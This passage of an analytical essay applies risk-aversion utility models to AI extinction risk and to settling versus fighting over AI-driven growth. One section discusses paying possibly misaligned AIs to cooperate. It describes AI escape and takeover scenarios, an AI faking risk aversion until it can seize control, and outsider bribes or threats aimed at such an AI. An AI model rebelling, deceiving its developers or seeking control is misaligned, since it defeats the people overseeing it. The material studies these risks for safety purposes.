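| 1 | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2% |

The one-in-three risk is the paper's most striking result, but it is sensitive to the assumed yearly risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side of the equation drops to 5. Life today is already worth more than that, so the planner should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up".

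Jones avoids the problem in his second model by calculating the largest one-off risk worth taking. The planner can keep ordinary growth of 2% a year, or accept a single chance of extinction in return for 10% growth. The largest acceptable risk is 35% when γ is 1.01, 4.9% when it is 2 and 1.9% when it is 3. If AI instead delivers infinite consumption immediately, the limit rises to 93% for γ = 1.01, but only to 7.1% for γ = 2 and 2.6% for γ = 3.

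The 7.1% follows from Jones's utility function and discount rate. At γ = 2, the function is 7 − 1/c, so utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Infinite consumption would therefore add a seventh of the maximum, or about 14%. With his discount rate, ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, which leaves 7.1%.

### The constant for the value of life

The 7 in that formula is a constant that Jones adds to CRRA utility:

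u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), and u(c) = ū + ln c when γ = 1

Such a constant cancels out of a choice between a settlement and a gamble as long as it applies to every outcome. It matters here because the dead get zero whatever the constant is, so a larger ū makes life more valuable at every level of consumption and extinction worse. Jones chooses ū so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption, which gives ū = 6 at γ = 1, 7 at γ = 2 and 6.5 at γ = 3.

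The constant also implies a level of consumption at which life is no better than death. That level is 0.25% of today's American average at γ = 1, 14% at γ = 2 and 28% at γ = 3, or roughly $100, $5,700 and $11,000 a year. The last two are hard to believe, since many people live on less and want to go on living. A constant fitted to the average American evidently doesn't describe the very poor.

Still, these levels offer a way to choose the loser's remainder, ℓ, for a party that expects defeat to mean death. Suppose its people consume as much as Americans do today, and it can have either half the total for certain or a 90% chance of everything. Under logarithmic utility, the break-even growth multiple is 512 if a defeated party keeps what it has now, but only 1.3 if defeat is as bad as death on Jones's scale. In the second case, if γ = 2, the party should take the guaranteed half even without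 growth.

### Longer lives

An AI that speeds up growth might also cure diseases. If it halves the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, Jones finds that the planner's limit at 10% growth rises from 4.9% to 29% for γ = 2 and from 1.9% to 26.5% for γ = 3.

The jump comes from discounting. The planner discounts future utility by an effective 2% a year, half of it for mortality. Halving mortality lowers the rate to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more even if nobody consumes more. That justifies up to a 25% risk of losing everything, because three quarters of four thirds is one. The utility from extra years of life isn't capped the way the utility from extra consumption is.

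A planner who cares more about the distant future becomes more cautious if AI only raises consumption, but far less cautious if it also extends lives. At an effective discount rate of 0.55%, Jones's limit for infinite consumption at γ = 2 is 3.1% if AI does not extend lives. If AI also halves mortality, the effective discount rate falls to 0.05% and the limit rises to 91%.

In a contest between two parties, the effect depends on who would get the cures. If a settlement gives them to both sides, longer lives are a further reason to settle, because a party that risks destruction has more years to lose. Longer lives favour the gamble only if a party has to win to get the cures.

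Jones acknowledges that the model's planner can't spend money to make AI safer or wait until it becomes safer, and that either option could be better than accepting the risk or giving up AI. Jones also acknowledges that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and Jones says that this could justify lower limits.

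### When growth comes with both options

In Jones's model, people get fast growth only if they gamble. A high γ makes extra consumption less valuable, so it counts against using AI. When two parties can share the growth from AI, the guaranteed option includes most of the benefit, so a high γ counts in favour of settling.

His utility function can show the size of the difference. Suppose AI raises consumption a thousandfold at once, and there would be no growth without it. In the first row of the table, a party can stay at today's level or try for the thousandfold rise. In the second, it gets the thousandfold rise under a settlement but can try to double that by defeating its rival. Failure means death in both cases. The last two columns give the largest chance of failure the party should accept.

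| Certain outcome | Prize | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 54% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 5.1% | 0.007% |

Raising γ from 1 to 2 makes the party about four times as cautious about AI but about 700 times as cautious about war. At γ = 2, the thousandfold rise takes utility from 6 to 6.999. Utility cannot exceed 7, so a victory can add at most 0.001. Anyone who cites Jones's results as a reason to avoid the risks of AI should therefore oppose fighting over its benefits even more strongly.

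### Extinction that comes later

Growiec and Prettner give a planner a similar choice, but they don't assume that the danger passes once people have switched the AI on. They add the probabilities of two routes to catastrophe, both of which require that AI able to do all human work arrives and then takes over. The first also requires its goals to be wrong from the start. The second requires them to be right at first but impossible to correct when they later go wrong. If each step has a 50% chance, the routes have probabilities of 12.5% and 6.25%, so the total risk of catastrophe is about 19%.

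They find that a planner with realistic risk aversion would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and might prefer not to develop such AI at all if some risk remained. According to their introduction, only the assumption that utility has no upper limit overturns this result. A large enough gain in consumption can then make up for the chance of extinction, though the planner would still pay a remarkable amount to reduce that chance.

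The limit matters so much partly because of how they scale utility. They give both death and bare subsistence a utility of zero, so CRRA utility at γ = 2 becomes 1 − 1/c, where c is consumption in multiples of subsistence. If people consume 20 times subsistence today and would stay there without AI, their utility is 0.95 out of a possible 1, so even infinite consumption justifies a risk of no more than 5%. The maximum risk is 22% at γ = 1.5 and 0.25% at γ = 3. With logarithmic utility, a thousandfold rise in consumption justifies a risk of 70%, and a larger rise justifies more.

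A continuing danger can be much worse than a single one of the same size. If utility is constant and people discount it at a rate ρ, a permanent yearly extinction risk of m is as bad as a one-off risk of m / (m + ρ). At a discount rate of 1%, a 1% yearly risk is equivalent to a one-off risk of 50%. Growiec and Prettner try discount rates from 0.2%, where the equivalent one-off risk is 83%, to 5%, where it is 17%.

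None of this changes the choice between settling and fighting if the extinction risk is the same either way, because the risk then reduces the better option's advantage without reversing it. But if a race for dominance makes people build AI less carefully, the added risk counts against the gamble.

### Paying an AI system not to rebel

The gambler can also be an AI system whose goals differ from those its developers intended. It can try to seize control, or it can cooperate in return for a payment it may spend on its own goals. Carl Shulman explored this idea in a 2010 paper. Salamon presented it in a short talk, *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, and described it as joint work with Shulman that was "mostly his".

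Salamon's example is an AI that estimates an 80% chance of taking over the universe if it tries to escape, and a 20% chance that people will catch it and shut it down. It could instead cooperate for a small reward, which it thinks it has a more than 80% chance of getting. Its choice depends on how quickly its utility levels off as it gains resources. An AI that wants a limited number of copies of some genome will prefer a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10% chance of all of it if a trillionth has enough room for the copies, but it will gamble if the copies would fill the universe.

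Salamon thought such deals would work only with AIs of intermediate power. People don't need a deal with an AI too weak to threaten them, and an AI will refuse a deal if it is more likely to escape than people are to keep their promise. Small promises help because they are easier to believe.

Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose that companies train their AIs to be risk-averse, as a second line of defence in case the AIs turn out to have the wrong goals. A risk-neutral AI with an even chance of taking over would demand more than half the universe to cooperate. They recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) instead:

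u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of future payments, and α sets how risk-averse it is. Their main example uses α = 0.01. A rebellion has a 50% chance of winning an enormous fortune, W, and otherwise leaves the AI with nothing. If it cooperates, it expects a 51% chance that people will pay it x dollars and a 49% chance that they will break their promise and pay nothing. Since u(0) = 0, it cooperates when

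0.51 · (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5 · (1 − e^(−0.01W))

Utility can't exceed 1, so the right side is at most 0.5. To be sure of cooperation, people need to offer enough to satisfy

1. 1 − e^(−0.01x) > 0.5 / 0.51
2. e^(−0.01x) < 0.01 / 0.51 = 1/51
3. x > 100 · ln 51 = 393.2

An offer of $394 is therefore enough, however large W is. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, this amounts to a wage of about ten cents a day. In general, if the AI expects payment with probability q and a successful rebellion with probability p, the offer has to exceed

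(1/α) · ln(q / (q − p))

The offer rises slowly as the two probabilities approach each other. With p = 0.5, the offer is $70 when q is 0.99, $179 when q is 0.6 and $852 when q is 0.5001. When q falls to 0.5 or below, no sum is guaranteed to work.

The offer is inversely proportional to α. With an α of 0.000001, the AI is almost risk-neutral over $1,000 but would still accept $3.94 million to cooperate, or a wage of about $1,000 a day. A very high α causes a different problem. Once α exceeds about 0.07, the AI would prefer a 99% chance of stealing $10 to a 51% chance of $394.

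### Why CARA and not CRRA

The size of the prize does not affect the required payment because CARA utility has a ceiling. Thornley and MacAskill count the ceiling as an advantage, although CRRA utility also has one when γ is above 1. With logarithmic utility, the payment would have to grow almost in proportion to the prize. An AI that would have $1 left after a failed rebellion and could win $1,000 trillion would need a payment of about $508 trillion.

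Under CARA, unlike every version of CRRA, the necessary offer doesn't depend on the AI's present wealth. If the AI has savings S that it keeps whatever happens, every e^(−αw) in the comparison includes the same factor e^(−αS), which cancels, so the necessary offer is still $394. Under CRRA with γ = 2, the AI would require a payment of 50 times its savings, which is $5,000 for an AI with $100 and $500,000 for one with $10,000. Each payment would therefore make the next deal more expensive.

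This independence also makes training easier, because a developer can tell whether an AI chose correctly between two small gambles without knowing how much it owns, what it expects to earn or whether it counts its copies' wealth as its own.

CARA has a further advantage when bets are repeated. An agent with another kind of risk aversion may refuse a single bet but accept a thousand independent copies of it, because the gains and losses average out. If many copies of an AI reasoned this way, they might all agree to gamble. A CARA agent refuses any bet for which the average of e^(−αX), where X is the gain or loss, is above 1. For n independent copies of the bet taken together, the average is that number to the nth power, which is also above 1, so the agent refuses the whole set.

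Thornley and MacAskill concede that CARA describes people badly and that their AI's choices look silly. With α = 0.01, it would refuse an even chance of losing $70 or gaining the whole universe, and Rabin, in his theorem, treats this kind of behaviour as absurd in people. CARA also greatly reduces the growth needed to make a settlement better than a gamble on dominance. Suppose a party holds half of today's total, would keep that amount after a defeat, and is as risk-averse today as a party with logarithmic utility. Under CARA, it should prefer a guaranteed half to a 90% chance of everything once the total has grown 3.3-fold, compared with 512-fold under logarithmic utility. CARA implies that γ rises in proportion to wealth, which the studies of investors don't support.

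### Objections to the proposal

Critics accept the arithmetic more readily than the assumption that training can produce such preferences. Developers can test an AI on gambles worth $100,000 but not on a real opportunity to take over the world, and an AI that already has other goals might fake risk aversion until it gets that opportunity. Thornley and MacAskill reply that an AI may learn a simple utility function quickly, before it is capable of such deception. They also cite early experiments in which risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high stakes.

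Another worry is that payment only postpones a rebellion, since a cautious AI could take the money until it was almost certain to succeed. Thornley and MacAskill accept that their scheme fails with extremely powerful AIs, and hope that people can first pay weaker ones to reveal their true goals and help make later systems safe. Some critics doubt that a paid confession would persuade governments of the danger as well as a failed takeover would, but an attempted takeover might succeed.

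Safety research is also hard to check, so an AI might earn its wage with work that only looks good. The proposed remedy is to pay later, when people can judge the work properly. A five-year delay raises the necessary offer from $394 to about $633. Delaying payment works only if the AI believes people will still be able and willing to pay.

Critics also point out that a risk-averse AI might seek control for the sake of safety, since people are a source of risk. Thornley and MacAskill answer with the example of an AI that wants blue paperclips and fears a disaster that would create 2,000 red ones. The disaster has a 20% chance, and only a successful rebellion can prevent it, so rebelling cuts the risk to 10%. But if the AI cooperates and gets paid, it can make 394 blue paperclips even in a disaster, which leaves only a 9.8% chance of a disaster with no compensation. The AI prefers to cooperate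 because, under CARA, some compensation is almost as good as preventing the disaster. This answer depends on the payment still being useful after a disaster, which it might not be if the disaster were a war that destroyed the AI and everything it had made.

Outsiders could try to bribe the AI too. If the AI thinks a rival has a 50% chance of keeping its promises and a developer has a 51% chance of paying $394, the rival can't outbid the developer, even by offering the universe. Threats are more worrying, because CARA utility has no lower limit. The same AI would give up an almost certain fortune in blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. A developer would have to convince the AI that obeying a threat was riskier than reporting it.

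The table compares these calculations with the choice between a settlement and a gamble on dominance.

| Calculation | Certain option | Risky option | Curvature | Greater risk aversion favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Life without advanced AI, with ordinary growth or none | Fast growth, with a risk of extinction | CRRA plus a constant, γ from 1 to 3 | Avoiding AI |
| Growiec and Prettner | Life without transformative AI | Very fast growth, with a risk of extinction now or later | CRRA, with a ceiling in the main case | Avoiding AI or paying for safety |
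| Salamon | A small reward, if people keep their promise | An 80% chance of the universe | Utility that levels off | Taking the reward |
| Thornley and MacAskill | None, since payment has a 51% chance | A 50% chance of everything | CARA, α = 0.01 per dollar | Taking the likelier payment |
| Settlement between rivals | A share of the enlarged total | A chance of nearly all of it | CRRA, any γ | Settling |

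## Putting the numbers together and testing the result

A complete calculation needs a number for every symbol. Suppose a state holds half of today's total, and its rival offers an equal split of the future total. The state's generals think their side has a 70% chance of taking everything if it fights.

Suppose the state expects growth of 10% a year for 25 years, as Jones assumes if nothing goes wrong. The total then grows by a factor of 1.1^25, or 10.8. If the state's population and the fraction of output consumed stay the same, consumption per head grows by the same factor. The settlement gives the state 5.4, and a victory gives it 10.8 if war destroys nothing. After a defeat, it keeps the 0.5 it has now.

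The state still needs a value for γ. Estimates from work, taxes and life satisfaction mostly fall between 1 and 2, and those from share prices mostly fall above 2. Elminejad and colleagues consider 5 plausible in finance, though not in economics, and find that 10 doesn't fit most estimates. The state can therefore start with 1, 2 and 3, and add 0.5 as a test.

At γ = 2 the utilities are −0.185 for the settlement, −0.093 for victory and −2 for defeat, so

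p* = (2 − 0.185) / (2 − 0.093) = 0.95

The same steps give the other break-even values. The growth multiples and shares in the table are for a 70% chance of winning.

| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even win probability | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.994 |
| Break-even growth multiple | 891 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Smallest acceptable share | 58% | 40% | 14% | 8% |
| Decision | Gamble | Settle | Settle | Settle |

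The state should settle if its γ is above about 0.74. Most of the evidence suggests that it is, although Chetty's unadjusted average of 0.71 is slightly below that threshold and the laboratory average of 0.33 is far below it.

The growth forecast is easier to dispute. Some of the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues objected that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. The survey's median forecast for rapid AI progress implies only a 2.3-fold rise by 2050, which is barely enough for a settlement at γ = 2 and not enough at γ = 1. The 80% range for annual growth in 2050 was wide, from 1% to 7%. Growth of 7% a year for 25 years would multiply the total by 5.4, just enough for a settlement at γ = 1. At 1% a year, the total would grow only 1.3-fold, and the state should gamble even at γ = 3.

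### A smaller offer and better odds

The next table shows how p* changes if the rival offers only a tenth of the total. The party again keeps 0.5 after a defeat.

| Growth | Offer | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8-fold | Half | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.994 |
| 10.8-fold | A tenth | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Thousandfold | Half | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.9995 | Above 0.9999 |
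| Thousandfold | A tenth | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.9955 | Above 0.9999 |

After 10.8-fold growth, a tenth of the total is worth 1.08 times today's total, a little over twice what the state holds now. If the state has a 70% chance of winning, it should refuse this offer unless its γ is at least 2.5. Even a much weaker state, with a 30% chance, should refuse at γ = 1, but not at γ = 2.

In the thousandfold case from Drexler's talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a guaranteed tenth is worth 200 times the state's present holdings, but the state shouldn't necessarily accept it. Under logarithmic utility, p* is 0.697, so a state with a 70% chance of winning should still fight, though only just.

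If the state instead expects to win nine times in ten, and its rival again offers half, then after 10.8-fold growth it should settle only if its γ is above about 1.6. At γ = 1 it should refuse half and demand at least 74% of the total, while at γ = 2 it should accept as little as 33%. After thousandfold growth it should accept half at either value, though only narrowly at γ = 1.

### Settlement reliability

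So far the promised share has always arrived. Let q, the settlement reliability, be the probability that it does, and suppose that a broken settlement leaves a party with the same ℓ as a defeat. It should then settle when

q · u(sG) + (1 − q) · u(ℓ) ≥ p · u(dG) + (1 − p) · u(ℓ)

Subtracting u(ℓ) from both sides gives

q · (u(sG) − u(ℓ)) ≥ p · (u(dG) − u(ℓ))

Dividing by u(dG) − u(ℓ) turns the left side into q times the break-even probability:

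p ≤ q · p*

The state in the first example, which has a 70% chance of winning, therefore needs a settlement that is at least 90% reliable at γ = 1, 74% at γ = 2 and just over 70% at γ = 3. A state with a 90% chance of winning needs a settlement that is at least 95% reliable at γ = 2, and at γ = 1 it should fight even if it trusts its rival completely.

When p* is close to 1, the rule amounts to comparing p with q. After thousandfold growth, a party with γ = 2 should accept half of the total whenever it thinks the promise is slightly more likely to be kept than its army is to win. If a change to the agreement would raise q from 90% to 95%, the party should accept a cut in its share from 50% to 0.9% in exchange. With logarithmic utility, it should accept a cut to 35%.

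*Risk-Averse AIs* reaches the same result with CARA utility, in its example of an AI that prefers a 51% chance of payment to a 50% chance of everything. A party with γ = 2 that expects thousandfold growth would likewise prefer a 51% chance of half to a 50% chance of everything, since 0.51 × 0.9995 is 0.5097. A party with logarithmic utility would not, since 0.51 × 0.909 is only 0.464. Thornley and MacAskill conclude that their AI cares more about an offer's credibility than its size. To make offers credible, they suggest public commitments, legal bodies with a duty to pay, and communication channels that nobody ever uses for fake offers. They also warn that an AI may doubt a promise that falls due after society has changed radically. Two states that agree today to divide the economy of 2050 have the same problem.

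Military alliances offer a rough idea of how often states honour promises that are hard to keep. Leeds, Long and Mitchell, in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000), counted only what each treaty required, since many treaties apply only to certain enemies or regions and don't oblige the allies to fight, and found that alliances were reliable 74.5% of the time. *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war* (2018) extended the data to 1816–2003 and found a rate of only 50%, with a sharp difference between earlier and later years. A 2023 report by FFI, Norway's defence research institute, also describes the rate in recent studies as low.

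In the first example, the right choice depends on whether the rate is 74.5% or 50%. At γ = 2, the state should settle if its chance of winning is below 71% at the higher rate, or below 48% at the lower one. Its chance is 70%, so it should settle only at the higher rate. Neither rate transfers easily to a settlement over AI, though. An alliance is tested in war only after it has failed to deter an attack, and aggressors may pick victims whose allies look unreliable, so both rates may be too low for promises in general.

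Unequal shares may make a settlement less reliable, because the richer side could later take the rest. Drexler argues in the 2024 article *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* that defences can be stable even when resources are very unequal, but he leaves the details for further work. If he is wrong, a party that accepts a tenth must also accept a lower q.

The rule changes if a broken settlement is better or worse than a defeat. A state that disarms and is then betrayed might keep only 0.25. With γ = 2, 10.8-fold growth and a settlement that is 80% reliable, it should settle only if its chance of winning is below 55%, instead of 76%. If it keeps its forces and could fight on the same terms after a betrayal, the settlement's reliability, q, no longer matters and the test is again p ≤ p*. But those forces would also allow it to betray its rival.

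Settling in stages reduces the need for trust, because each side can check that the other has delivered before it makes the next concession. Thornley and MacAskill consider an AI asked to do a task that lowers its chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would want almost 2% of the universe in return, while their example of a risk-averse AI would want $1.99. States can make similar small trades. If a state has an even chance of winning and expects thousandfold growth, then at γ = 2 it should give up one percentage point of that chance if its rival raises what it would keep after a defeat from 0.5 to 0.51. At γ = 1 it should ask for that amount to be raised to 0.58, and if it is risk-neutral, to about 20.

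### Uncertainty about growth and γ

A party that is unsure about growth should average the utilities of the possible outcomes, not just use the average forecast. The more risk-averse it is, the more the low-growth case counts. Suppose the total is equally likely to double or to grow a thousandfold, which averages to 501-fold growth. At γ = 2, the choice is the same as if the total were certain to grow fourfold, and p* is 0.86. Under logarithmic utility, it is the same as if growth were certain to be 45-fold.

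Uncertainty about γ is harder to handle because each γ gives a different utility function. One solution is to rescale the functions so that defeat always has a utility of 0 and dominance a utility of 1. The gamble then has an expected utility of p for every γ, and the settlement has a utility of p*, so the party can average p* across the values of γ it considers possible.

Suppose a party gives equal weight to γ = 0.5 and γ = 2, and expects thousandfold growth and an offer of half. The two values of p* are 0.70 and 0.9995, which average 0.85. Averaging the coefficients instead gives γ = 1.25 and a p* of 0.97. A party with a 90% chance of winning should therefore gamble if it averages the probabilities, but settle if it averages the coefficients.

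The answer of 0.85 rests on the assumption that the move from defeat to dominance is equally valuable under both functions. People's choices can't confirm this, because multiplying a utility function by ten doesn't change which options maximize it. As *Risk-Averse AIs* points out, differences in utility only express preferences between gambles. Other assumptions give very different results.

| What has the same value under both functions | Combined p* |
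|---|---|
| The move from defeat to dominance | 0.85 |
| A small gain for a party that holds 0.5 | 0.70 |
| A small gain for a party that holds 500 | 0.999 |

If the two utility functions are scaled so that a small gain at today's holdings has the same value under both, dominance adds about 87 times as much utility at γ = 0.5 as at γ = 2, so the lower γ almost entirely determines the result. If they are scaled to give a small gain at the settlement the same value instead, moving from defeat to dominance adds over 360 times as much utility at γ = 2 as at γ = 0.5, so the higher γ determines the result.

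Philosophers have the same difficulty when they weigh moral theories that measure value in different units. *Moral Uncertainty Tool* (2021), a website about such choices, lists several ways to put theories on a common scale. One gives each theory the same range, which corresponds to the first row of the table. Another gives each the same variance. This second method yields a p* of 0.84 when applied to defeat, settlement and dominance with equal weight on each, but adding other outcomes would change the figure.

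A party can sometimes avoid choosing a scale. In this example, every positive scaling gives a combined p* between 0.70 and 0.9995. A party whose chance of winning is below 70% should therefore settle under both values of γ, and so under any weighting of them. At 90%, the decision depends on the scale, and the party should say which one it chose.

### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time. It starts with γ = 2, an offer of half, a fully reliable settlement, a winner that takes everything and a loser that keeps 0.5. The last two columns give the highest chance of victory at which a party should still settle.

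| Input | Range | After 10.8-fold growth | After thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement reliability | 0.5 to 1 | 0.48 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.9995 |
| Guaranteed share | 10% to 50% | 0.56 to 0.95 | 0.9955 to 0.9995 |
| Growth multiple | 1.9 to 706 | 0.64 to 0.999 | Not applicable |
| γ, lower range | 0.5 to 2 | 0.63 to 0.95 | 0.70 to 0.9995 |
| Loser's remainder | A tenth of the future total down to 0.025 | 0.89 to 0.998 | 0.89 to 0.99997 |
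| Winner's share | 100% down to 76% | 0.951 to 0.966 | 0.9995 to 0.9997 |
| γ, upper range | 3 to 10 | 0.994 to almost 1 | Above 0.9999 |

Reliability matters most at both levels of growth. The size of the share matters second most after 10.8-fold growth but hardly matters after thousandfold growth, when even a tenth is 200 times what a defeated party keeps. This ranking depends partly on the range tested for each input. For example, if a party is sure that its rival will keep a promise at least 90% of the time, reliability matters less than the growth multiple and the lower range of γ.

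After 10.8-fold growth, raising γ from 0.5 to 2 reverses the decision for any party whose chance of winning is between 63% and 95%. Raising it from 3 to 10 changes the decision only for a party whose chance is at least 99.4%. The dispute over the equity premium is mostly about the upper range of γ, so it matters much less here than whether γ is a little below 1, about 1 or closer to 2.

There are exceptions when growth or the offer is small. With the economists' 2.3-fold growth and an offer of half, p* is 0.85 at γ = 3 and 0.999 at γ = 10. With 10.8-fold growth and an offer of a tenth, p* is 0.79 and 0.999 at the same two values of γ. In both cases, a party with a 90% chance of winning should fight at γ = 3 and settle at γ = 10, so its choice depends on the argument about share prices.

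### Common errors and how to spot them

The most common mistake is to let the loser's remainder grow with the total without noticing, which happens easily when someone writes all the payoffs as percentages. The sign is that p* doesn't change when G does. A growing remainder may be realistic, but then growth can't be the reason to settle. Drexler lists goods that many people can use at once, such as information, among the reasons for less conflict. If a defeated party also got the new software and medical knowledge, its remainder would grow and the gamble would become less dangerous.

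Setting the remainder to zero has the opposite effect. At any γ of 1 or more, the spreadsheet either gives p* as exactly 1 and the smallest acceptable share as zero, or reports an error. Replacing the zero with an arbitrary tiny number only hides the problem, because at γ = 2 the smallest acceptable share then rises and falls with that number.

A γ estimated from small bets can be far too high or far too low. Loss aversion often makes it too high, and then the smallest acceptable settlement is barely above the loser's remainder even when victory is nearly certain. The estimate can be too low for one of the AIs in *Risk-Averse AIs*, which is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and an even chance of $2,001 or nothing. A CRRA function fitted to that choice, counting only the prizes, has a γ below 0.001, which would favor fighting for any party whose odds are even slightly better than the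 share on offer. Yet the same AI is so averse to risk at large stakes that it would take a 51% chance of $3.94 million over a 50% chance of the universe. A party can check for either error by estimating γ again from a choice that involves a large part of someone's lifetime resources. If the two estimates differ widely, it should not use the one from the small bet.

It is also easy to use total output where the payoffs should be consumption per head. A G larger than the rise in the average person's consumption is a sign of this mistake. Suppose output grows 10.8-fold, but consumption falls from 80% to 40% of output and the population grows by half. Consumption per head then grows only 3.6-fold. Using 3.6 instead of 10.8 lowers p* from 0.77 to 0.65 under logarithmic utility, so the state with a 70% chance of winning should fight instead of settling. The gap between growth in output and growth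 in consumption per head could be much wider. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a future in which growth speeds up but people don't benefit, because AI systems keep a growing share of the economy for themselves. Even if total output grew a thousandfold, half of it might then buy people no more than they have now.
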